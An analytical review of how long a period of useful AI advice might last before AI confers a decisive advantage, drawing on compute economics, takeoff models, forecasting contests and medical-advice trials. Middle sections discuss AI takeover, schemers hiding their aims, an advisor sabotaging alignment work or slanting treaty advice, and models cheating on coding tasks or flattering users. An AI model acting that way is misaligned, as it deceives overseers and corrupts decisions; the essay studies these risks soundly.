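Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace researchers, the companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee, but if research needs the two in fixed proportions, the ratio should hardly have changed. Whitfill and Wu collected estimates of headcount, wages, chip rental prices and training compute, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then measured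 how strongly compute per employee responded to relative prices.

The response was strong, with an elasticity of 2.58. On that estimate compute and labour are good substitutes, and there is no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments instead, because a researcher at a leading company may need experiments close to the size of its largest models, and those models have grown enormously. They defined the number of such experiments as E = x·K/T, where T is the compute used for training frontier models and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. Counted this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Yet the companies kept spending a rising share of their money on experiments, as if they had no substitute. The estimated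 elasticity was −0.10. Economic theory rules out a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data aren't enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research to training compute, one to three at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed much. The first estimate is not very stable either, falling to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They call all their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and so implies a ceiling, unlike the original estimate. With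 equal weights, that ceiling would be above 300.

An elasticity near zero also fits poorly with the history of the field. If the number of near-frontier experiments had stayed constant and extra staff could not compensate, software progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find. But Cunningham and colleagues describe that progress as smooth and steady. Either the companies ran more useful experiments each year, or researchers found ways to make progress without more of them.

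In their paper with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu call their own earlier findings inconclusive. They propose that AI companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

Until someone does this, forecasters have to use judgement. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a 2026 note by Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports the value used in the AI Futures Model. The median corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.87, and the plausible range includes 1. With equal weights, the median puts the ceiling at about 100, which is far too high to guarantee a slow takeoff. The case for a long window needs an elasticity closer to 0.5, or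 experiments that must grow along with frontier models.

### Whether researchers can work around the shortage

Tom Davidson replied to the bottleneck argument in April 2025, a few months before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates. As in his paper with Eth, he pointed to smaller experiments and smarter use of compute. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Eth, also mention progress that needs no experiments and better ways of predicting large models from small ones.

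Better prediction is the most promising of these workarounds, but under Whitfill and Wu's definition of E, AI researchers would have to keep improving x to escape the ceiling, so that each generation could learn what it needs from relatively smaller tests than the last. A fixed ability to extrapolate, however good, isn't enough, because x then multiplies the number of experiments by the same amount every year. AI researchers might well keep improving x for a while, but nobody has shown how far this can go, and some of the most valuable ideas, such as the transformer, look unimpressive in small tests.

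Reducing the compute needed for each experiment helps less than it seems to. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a company can repeat last year's experiments with a tenth of the compute. But it will also use the better software to train a stronger frontier model. If useful experiments have to scale up with that model, the company can run no more of them than before.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence on compute is mixed. They write that the limited available data would rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, but that it is unclear whether experiments need this.

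Even without this bottleneck, it is far from certain that progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models only the chips that run automated researchers and deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. Progress keeps accelerating in 49 per cent of his simulations. Adding either shortage would presumably lower that figure.

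### How fast the supply of chips grows

If hardware limits AI progress, the length of the window depends on how quickly the world can add computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3 times a year, doubling roughly every seven months. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown faster, at 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, although data after 2024 are scarce. It can't grow faster than the total stock indefinitely, because eventually a single run would need every available chip.

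So progress would not start out slow in a hardware-limited world. If labour is plentiful and only compute holds research back, software efficiency would improve about as fast as the stock of research chips grows, assuming r is about 1, as Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate. If that stock grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, software efficiency would improve at close to its recent pace.

Growth at that rate is expensive. Chan and colleagues note that frontier AI companies are already investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and overall economic growth as possible limits on further expansion. Kwa assumed in his forecast that compute would grow by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029 and about 2 in 2030, after which growth would slow gradually to a factor of 1.25 a year by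 2058.

If compute for both research and training only doubled each year, and software efficiency doubled with it, the two together would improve AI fourfold a year, compared with about tenfold recently. Measured in doublings, that is about 60 per cent of the recent pace (s2 = 0.6), so eight years of progress at the recent pace would take more than 13 years.

### Better chips and more chips

AI could also speed up the supply of hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops besides the one in software. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds the machines TSMC uses). Existing factories then produce better chips, which run more and better AI researchers. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots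 build and run more factories, along with the mines and transport that supply them.

Both loops are slower than the software loop, where the main delay is about three months of training. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but the design makes little difference until there are enough of the new chips. NVIDIA's AI chip revenue had been doubling about every 12 months, and from this Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate that making as many chips as already exist would take about a year. Companies could shorten this delay by reserving more of the new chips for frontier AI. The chip-production loop takes years because it requires building factories first.

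The two loops will probably start later as well. Much of the knowledge in chip research passes from master to apprentice inside companies that don't develop AI, so there is little data to train on. Testing an idea also often means making something physical. Chip production needs capable robots too, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

But the slow loops are more likely to sustain themselves. Davidson and colleagues very roughly estimate the chance of accelerating progress at 50 per cent for software alone, 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and 90 per cent for all three loops. They think software could multiply effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) by about 10^12 before reaching physical limits, chip technology by a further 10^6, and chip production by another 10^5 using energy captured on Earth. These estimates leave out regulation,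 conflict and other human obstacles.

They describe three scenarios but don't estimate how long a takeoff would last. In the gradual one, software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress, which starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up once chip production is automated. In the bumpy one, software improves rapidly until effective compute has grown about a thousandfold, then progress slows and the hardware loops take over, fairly slowly at first. In the rapid one, a large software explosion lasting months produces AI good enough to shorten the hardware delays before progress has noticeably slowed.

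The delays therefore limit how quickly a hardware-driven takeoff can begin, but they are much weaker evidence about how fast it can become. In the gradual scenario, AI progress eventually doubles effective compute every few months or faster. Davidson and colleagues point out that fruit flies, which have small brains, can double their numbers in about a day, although a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can. The slow early years matter most to someone trying to use the window.

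### METR's simpler model

Kwa's forecast for METR shows what AI progress could look like if nearly complete automation never sets off an explosion. He built it as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. In it, research output is proportional to

(L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ

L is human research labour, f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated, and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ set how strongly output responds to labour and compute, respectively. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI has automated 99 per cent of tasks, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour. Kwa's assumptions imply an α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so this extra labour multiplies research output by only 1.6 to 5. Most of the remaining growth has to come from compute.

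The model's median date for 99 per cent automation is 2032 (the note gives both mid-2032 and late 2032). By 2035, most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times the research output, and software 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient. Over the nine years from January 2026, that means software efficiency multiplies by about 2 to 6 a year on average, compared with Kwa's starting rate of 5. So in most of the simulations, software improves on average at most slightly faster than it did at the start, even though AI does nearly all of the research by the end.

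This is partly because Kwa built his model so that AI never automates the last fraction of research and never gains the superhuman research taste that drives the later stages of the AI Futures Model. Kwa says he is forecasting when automation arrives, and that the takeoff afterwards could be faster than his model predicts. His result shows that AI could transform research by the mid-2030s without a software explosion, but it isn't evidence against one.

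### How long a window this implies

Whitfill and Wu, Davidson and colleagues, and Kwa don't forecast the length of the window, so the figures here come from putting their results into the formula. Some people expect a much longer transition for other reasons. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to change the world "gradually over decades", mainly because organisations learn to use it slowly.

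Suppose advisors become useful three years' worth of progress before full automation, and a decisive advantage requires another three years' worth afterwards. Suppose also that computing power keeps growing at its recent pace and that automating research brings only a one-off gain. If that gain doubles research effort, it shortens the window by about four months, to a little under six years. If effort rises 32-fold, it shortens the window by about a year and a half, to about four and a half years. If a decisive advantage instead requires eight years' worth of progress after full automation, the window lasts roughly nine and a half to eleven years. If computing power grows more slowly, doubling each year, all these windows would be about two thirds longer, and any physical lag would extend them further.

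The assumption most likely to be wrong is that research effort has a ceiling. If x keeps rising, or if compute and labour substitute for each other as easily as Whitfill and Wu's first estimate suggests, hardware no longer limits the pace of progress and the shorter forecasts apply.

The bumpy scenario lies in between. At the recent pace, a thousandfold gain in effective compute takes about three years, but software improvements might deliver it within months. If a decisive advantage required eight years of progress at that pace, the remaining five years' worth would depend largely on hardware and could still take several years. A minister would then suddenly get much better advisors and have several years to use them.

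## The case that there is no usable interval

The estimates so far, from a few months to more than a decade, assume that AI can give useful advice before it can confer a decisive advantage. Some people think AI able to transform human judgment would already be able to take power, or that nobody could safely rely on it. Others expect AI to master AI research well before it can give sound strategic advice. Useful advisors may also arrive first, but so soon before AI confers a decisive advantage that nobody benefits much from them.

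### Help that arrives together with the danger

On what Carlsmith calls the "no sweet spot view", by the time leading AI systems can radically improve society's ability to handle AI safely, they can also disempower humanity, whatever precautions people have taken. He adds that the danger could come first, since disempowering humanity might take less capability than radically helping it.

The view is plausible because many of the skills that make an AI a useful advisor would also help to gain a decisive advantage. An AI that could plan a treaty negotiation better than a minister's best diplomats would have to predict what foreign leaders want and what would change their minds, and it could use those predictions to manipulate them. Carlsmith discusses a similar worry about alignment research, which may require AI to think hard about human psychology, game theory and computer security.

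But an AI needs opportunities as well as skills to take power, and people can restrict its opportunities. Carlsmith points out that better precautions widen the sweet spot and that AI can help with them, for instance by checking mathematically that software is secure or watching for AI systems that operate without permission. A system that only drafts analyses on a ministry's isolated computers has fewer ways to seize power than an equally capable one that runs a company's servers, though it could still try to mislead its readers.

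Some uses of AI also require less capability than others. Carlsmith suggests that AI can help with coordination at a lower level of capability than alignment research requires. If so, AI might help governments agree to stop short of dangerous systems even if there is no period when it can safely do alignment research. People could then use the time to work on alignment themselves.

If the no-sweet-spot view is right, nobody should count on AI to make society far more competent before the danger arrives. But smaller improvements are enough to begin the usable interval, and an AI could probably make a ministry's forecasts somewhat better before it could take over the world.

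### Whether alignment has to come first

Leahy and co-authors, whom Carlsmith quotes, made a related argument about trust in 2024. They wrote that the plan of aligning AI step by step with AI's help has "an ordering error", because people have to solve alignment before they can use powerful AI safely and effectively. They also argued that the plan never explains who solves it.

The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of AI takeover, go further. According to a statement from early 2024 that Carlsmith also quotes, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by "uploading" minds to computers, and then leave alignment to the resulting smarter people. Carlsmith expects that this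 would take a while and probably require something like a sustained global pause in AI development.

The main reason to put alignment first is the risk of sabotage. An AI that wanted power would have a motive to do good work on AI capabilities and bad work on anything that might restrain it. As the minister's advisor, it might forecast elections and harvests accurately but overstate how close the rival was to a breakthrough and find a fatal flaw in every draft of the treaty. Its good record on other questions would make the bad advice more persuasive.

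Carlsmith replies that to get help, people only need AI that does alignment research safely at the level of the best human experts, not an aligned superintelligence. Such AI can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because one of those would qualify. So anyone who thinks humans could align a superintelligence unaided should also think they could build the weaker system. But MIRI's leaders doubt that today's humans could align a superintelligence at all, and this argument gives them little reason to change their minds. Carlsmith has to rely on his further judgement that the weaker system is much easier to align.

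He also doubts that the first AIs able to do this work must be schemers, meaning AIs that hide their aims in order to gain power. A research field can have a long-term goal even though each AI in it only performs short tasks. Writing in 2025, he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and he expected that the first expert-level systems, if they came soon, would be similar. Some people he has talked to think instead that any AI that does serious science will at some point ask itself what it really wants, find that this differs from what humans want, and decide to act on it.

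If an advisor might be scheming, the minister can still use the parts of its work that her staff can check, such as the design of an inspection system. Carlsmith finds the option of getting work out of schemers frightening and at most temporary, though he is more hopeful about it for research that experiments can test. A recommendation to sign the treaty is much harder to check. If Leahy and MIRI's leaders are right about powerful AI, the minister may therefore have a period when she can use AI advisors for forecasts and inspections, but none when she can rely on them for the final judgement.

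Aligning the advisor might not be enough either. According to *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, an AI competent at strategy and philosophy should apparently have moral uncertainty and keep its own options open instead of blindly serving human wishes. One person replied that developers could divide the work among different systems. Some would do philosophical research without any sense of themselves as actors, others would use the results to plan on behalf of people or institutions, and others would follow instructions. Nobody has shown that this division would work in very capable systems, but an early advisor could plausibly be built this way.

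### AI research is easier to check than advice

Even if AI is harmless and obedient, it may learn to improve AI long before it learns to advise a minister. When a company trains a model to write faster code, it can automatically run the code, time it and reward the model, but it has no such test for advice on whether to sign a treaty.

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. The last column of the table applies his distinction to the minister's treaty.

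| Kind of work | How people check it | In AI research | In the treaty decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score | Predicting internet text more accurately | Forecasts of events that soon settle |
| Normal science | Experiments, data and mathematics | Interpreting the results of a training experiment | Whether inspectors can detect a hidden data centre |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Choosing an overall safety strategy | How much growth to give up for less risk |

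Much of the work of making AI more capable falls into the first two rows. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating normal science and a weak one of evaluating conceptual work, where experts can disagree indefinitely.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has made the most detailed case that philosophy will be hard to automate. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can settle a debate. In philosophy, perhaps no fixed number of arguments and counterarguments is enough. Dai compares philosophy to a theoretical computer that can revise its output. The computer may eventually settle on the right answer, but an observer can never tell whether the current answer is final.

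Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in response to past ideas. A company might train a model on human evaluations and then search for the arguments the model rates highest. But there are few good examples of proposing new ideas for a model to learn from, and changes in how people think happen inside their heads, where developers can't observe them for training. Dai sees no way to be confident that an AI could do without these two parts, especially in the long run. Such an AI might reach different answers than human reflection would have, and nobody would have a standard for detecting the difference.

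Dai gives a simpler comparison in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024). The image generators of the time drew convincing landscapes but gave hands six fingers. Good pictures of hands were scarce in the training data, as good philosophy is, but anyone could spot a bad hand and developers could photograph more good ones. Dai therefore thought generators would probably learn to draw hands, and he later noted that they had become much better at it. With philosophy, people can't quickly produce more good examples or easily tell whether a model is improving.

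One reader asked why ordinary training on philosophical texts and human feedback would not be enough. He also thought people would notice if AIs were bad at philosophy and would refuse to hand them power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. If the worry was advice that merely looks good, he added, economic policy seemed to have the same problem. Dai answered that societies can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but might not if many people used new technology to lock in their current values, or if AIs built to persuade won them over with bad philosophical arguments. He was uncertain about many of the other points, and thought this uncertainty left plenty of room for risk.

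This makes his argument strongest for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as what rights to give digital beings. It is weaker for much of what the minister needs, such as forecasts of a rival's progress, which take little philosophy. But she also has to know which questions to ask. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while they can see an unsolved safety problem, but may well deploy it if the problem is obscure. In *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* (2025), he says future AI advisors may also need help understanding such problems, so the minister can't assume that her advisor will raise them.

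### Whether advice can catch up

Poor feedback also holds back AI research to some extent. Carlsmith notes that models already cheat on coding tasks, and a model that flatters its users could endorse a company's bad research plan. Companies will also want to solve these problems for commercial reasons, since business strategies and drug research are hard to evaluate too. He expects automated experiments to help with conceptual work by testing ways for people and AIs to judge arguments together and by studying what happens inside the models. But he grants that much of this could come too late if AI research takes off first.

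*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gives reasons for optimism. Philosophical progress might be fast once it began, because philosophy mostly needs no laboratory. People also acquired some ability at philosophy as a by-product of general intelligence, even though evolution never selected them for true beliefs about it, and AI might do the same. But Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that AI might equally become very consistent while reasoning from the wrong starting points.

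Bentham's Bulldog suggests that human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reach, and that developers use the grades to improve the AIs. The improved AIs would then grade the next generation. The method relies on the fact that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. In a podcast published by Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to.

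Another proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to build several superintelligent AIs with different rules of reasoning, such as how far to trust intuition or prefer simple theories. Developers would see which rules did best on questions with checkable answers, then trust those rules on other questions. But the best rules might differ between the two kinds of question. The larger problem for a usable interval is that the proposal starts with superintelligence, which may already confer a decisive advantage. A ministry could try a weaker version earlier by comparing several advisors on forecasts whose outcomes are known, though this would be weak evidence about their moral judgement.

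Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, but does not say when this might happen. The estimate is therefore little help in judging whether good philosophical advice would arrive before AI confers a decisive advantage.

People can make up for some of an advisor's weaknesses. The minister's diplomats can do the bargaining while the AI forecasts how the other side will respond, and together they may decide better than either would alone. Clay and Ontiveros expect AI tools to speed up philosophical progress significantly, and they want philosophers to help develop the tools as well as use them. This kind of collaboration makes the usable interval start earlier, because the AI no longer has to be good at everything. But people can compensate only for weaknesses they know about,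 and only while they can keep up with the AI's output.

If AI research does come first, the window is shorter but need not disappear. Suppose a decisive advantage takes eight years' worth of progress, measured at the recent pace, after full automation. Suppose also that AI then improves at four times that pace and there is no physical lag. An advisor that becomes useful three years' worth of progress before full automation, when research runs at 1.5 times the recent pace, leaves a window of four years. One that becomes useful two years' worth of progress after full automation leaves 18 months. If AI instead improves at 20 times the recent pace after full automation, the windows shrink to about 29 months and less than four months. There is no window for advice that AI can give only after the decisive capability exists.

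### An interval that passes unnoticed

The last possibility is that advisors become useful before AI confers a decisive advantage, but nobody has time to use them. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes such a path, a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress, and the world faces superintelligence with much the same institutions it has now.

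On a path that Forethought calls "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it can carry out large tasks alone. Governments then understand their situation better when they face the later dangers. Forethought expects some of these changes before superintelligent agents arrive, because technology rarely advances in large jumps and today's AI already seems close to being capable enough to bring them about. People can also adopt a tool quickly once it is good enough. These reasons are general and don't include an estimate of how many years the early changes would last. Forethought is also more confident that the order of the changes matters than that it has the order right.

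Wide use of AI advisors would not be enough to create a usable interval. Forethought warns that AI built into social platforms and decision-making could manipulate or mislead people. If so, a government could rely on AI for years before superintelligence without making better decisions.

The interval is also hard to notice, because a ministry has no test for how long it has before someone gains a decisive advantage. Carlsmith notes that people might start too early and waste effort on work that a slightly better AI would have done far more efficiently. Waiting would avoid that waste, but it is a mistake if the interval will last four months rather than four years.

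The ministry also needs time to set up the advisor and act on its advice. If the window lasts only weeks, the advisor is useless unless someone has set it up beforehand.

However, going from full automation to a decisive advantage in weeks would require an extreme speed-up. Eight years' worth of progress in one month is 96 times the recent pace, far above even the fastest start in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. Such a speed-up also would not shorten the time the minister had with a useful advisor before full automation.

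## Whether AI advice is already good enough

The time before full automation counts towards the window only once AI advice is useful, and for some decisions it may be useful already. Three tests, each harder than the last, can help to estimate when the window opens. AI passes the forecasting test if its forecasts match those of the best human forecasters. It passes the decision test if experts in a controlled trial make better decisions with its advice than without it. It passes the strategy test if its advice improves decisions whose outcomes take years to show, such as the minister's decision on the treaty.

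### Forecasts against the best humans

The usual human standard for judging AI forecasts is the superforecaster, a person whose forecasts of world events have been much more accurate than other people's. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. A government with forecasts that good could gain up to eight months of warning.

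The best-known comparison comes from ForecastBench, a continuing contest in which AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to turn their reasoning into a single probability. If this system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance 41 per cent of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 per cent. The data therefore don't show a clear difference between these systems and superforecasters,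 but they don't establish that the two are equally good either.

Some ForecastBench questions come from templates filled with public data, such as share prices or counts of armed clashes. AI can do well on these by looking up a lot of past data, and it matched superforecasters on them in May 2026. Other questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and often concern one-off events that require more judgement. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions.

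The gap had been wide a few months earlier. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters at about 0.039 on market questions and the best AI at 0.059. It also reported that four Google DeepMind models led the superforecasters in a preliminary ranking in March 2026, but only one still did by April because more questions had settled.

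Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in this dispute, but its main objection is sound. Its *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a human score from 2024. The superforecasters answered 200 questions that year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the latest AI systems have answered none of those questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

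Another objection is that forecasters can see the current market price before they answer the market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, as of 11 August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than they would have by copying that price. None had clearly beaten it, after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity on these questions may therefore mean only that both stay close to a good market price, which the minister doesn't have for a rival's secret programme.

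Contests in which humans and AI answer the same questions in the same weeks avoid the problem of the old human score. The forecasting website Metaculus runs one between a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, and ten Metaculus Pros, professional forecasters picked by the site for their record. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and p is the probability the Pros gave. If the bots gave an event 70 per cent, the Pros gave it 80 per cent, and it happened, the bots score about −13. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) gives the bots' average score for each season so far. The last column converts each average into probabilities, as if every question had been yes-or-no.

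| Season | Bots' average score | Probability the bots gave to the true outcome, relative to the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. In the spring, the teams answered 99 questions in common, and the 95 per cent interval around their result ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so even then the bots could have been slightly better than the Pros or about 5 per cent worse by the measure in the last column. Individually, four of the ten Pros still finished the summer ahead of every bot, but Pros took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

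Choosing the right bots matters a great deal. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, about as badly as the best ten bots did in 2024. A ministry that uses a popular chatbot can't assume the chatbot will perform as well as the best specialised systems.

AI also won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, forecasting questions such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The human entrants competed for shares of a $5,000 prize. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies compares such wins to exhibition results, because the tournaments are not strict head-to-head contests. With hundreds of entrants, luck also plays a large part in who comes first. The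 narrow summer result against the Pros is better evidence of parity than the Cup.

### The forecasts a minister needs

Most forecasting contest questions are settled within months, but a minister may want to know whether a rival will reach a dangerous capability within five years if nobody signs a treaty. That question involves all four kinds of forecast on which Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says AI's skill is still unproven: conditional forecasts, causal forecasts, forecasts of AI progress and long-term forecasts. The post draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute.

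About a year before the post, the institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones. Its staff expected gradual improvement and thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose governments tend to sign treaties when a rival's programme is already close to success. Rivals would then look more dangerous after a treaty than without one, even if the treaty had slowed them down. An AI could try to separate the treaty's effect from the circumstances that led to it by holding other facts constant, such as the rival's current progress. It could consider all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no facts, which is too many for a human panel. The answers would be hard to check, since nobody can rerun history with one decision changed. The institute is therefore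 using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play it out many times. A good result there would be encouraging, but it might not carry over to rival states, which don't follow fixed rules as a game does.

Forecasts of AI progress have a worse record. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year, and the post counts this among their failures. Some experts attribute the errors to a single run of bad luck, because AI capabilities tend to advance together and a forecaster who is wrong about one will be wrong about many. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past, works badly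 for AI. Telling a forecasting system to assume rapid progress doesn't help much, because, according to the institute's staff, it then raises all its estimates without working out what would follow. Underestimates of AI progress would make the minister think she had more time than she did.

### Experts who decide with AI advice

An AI that matches a superforecaster may not improve a capable person's decisions, since the person also has to know when to believe the forecast. Medicine is a convenient field for studying this because many medical questions have known answers.

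In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. Twenty of the physicians had at least ten years' experience after their specialist training. Each physician first answered alone, then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited. After judging whether those sources supported CORA's answer, the physician could change their own.

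The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

This was not a randomised trial. Everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer, and no control group reconsidered without AI, so some of the gain could have come from thinking about the question twice. In the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA were both wrong, the physician never went on to find the right answer, which suggests that a second look did little. But these may have been the hardest questions, and a wrong suggestion may have discouraged further thought. The result is also more favourable than the earlier research, which Chanda and colleagues describe as mixed.

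By the same counts, CORA alone was right in 87.5 per cent of the decisions, so the physicians would have done better still by copying it every time. Their own judgement was most valuable when CORA was wrong, but they were easily misled in those cases. Physicians who had the right answer when CORA had a wrong one held firm 92 per cent of the time if none of its citations seemed to support its answer, but only 35 per cent of the time if at least one did. The drop is very large, although the comparison rests on just 48 decisions and a physician already inclined to agree with CORA may have read its citations more generously.

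These rates give a rough estimate of when advice becomes harmful. In cases where either the physician or the AI was right, but not both, physicians who had been wrong took correct advice 64 per cent of the time, and those who had been right gave up their answer 35 per cent of the time. With those habits, advice raises accuracy only if the AI is right in more than about 36 per cent of such cases. CORA was right in 78 per cent of them. If a citation always seemed to support the advice, the threshold would rise to about 46 per cent. Nobody knows the corresponding share for advice on treaties, and a minister with the same habits could make worse decisions if her advisor was usually wrong when they disagreed.

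CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, which was well behind the leading models by 2026, so a better system might have helped more. On a separate set of open-ended cases, the same design scored 62 per cent with Llama 4 and 80.5 per cent with GPT-5. But an advisor that has talked with a minister for weeks has more opportunity to flatter her than CORA had with the physician, because CORA answered a fixed question and had no information about what the physician hoped to hear.

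### Decisions that take years to judge

Organisations already pay for AI advice on harder questions. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry and has also worked for the British government. This shows that organisations want the advice, but not that it has improved their decisions. Hedge funds have been the quickest buyers, and they soon find out whether a forecast makes money, whereas a government that signs a treaty may wait years to learn whether it was wise.

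Nobody appears to have shown that AI advice improves strategic decisions. If such a decision takes five years to prove right or wrong, a trial that began in 2026 would not produce results until 2031, long after a two-year window had closed. Anyone who waits for those results before relying on AI advice will therefore not use it during a short window. The practical alternative is indirect evidence, and the closest substitute may be the quality of AI's judgement in research, where experts can assess the result within weeks.

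In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble the data it was built for. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

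The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two finished manuscripts. The authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. The median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30 per cent. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering were wrong to expect the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

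Most of the agents' problems came from poor judgement. They started with ideas much like the authors', then abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither used even half of its budget for model use. The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and their reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the flaws that the human experts later considered most damaging, but mixed them with many minor complaints. The agents needed to rethink the design, but they mostly responded by adding caveats.

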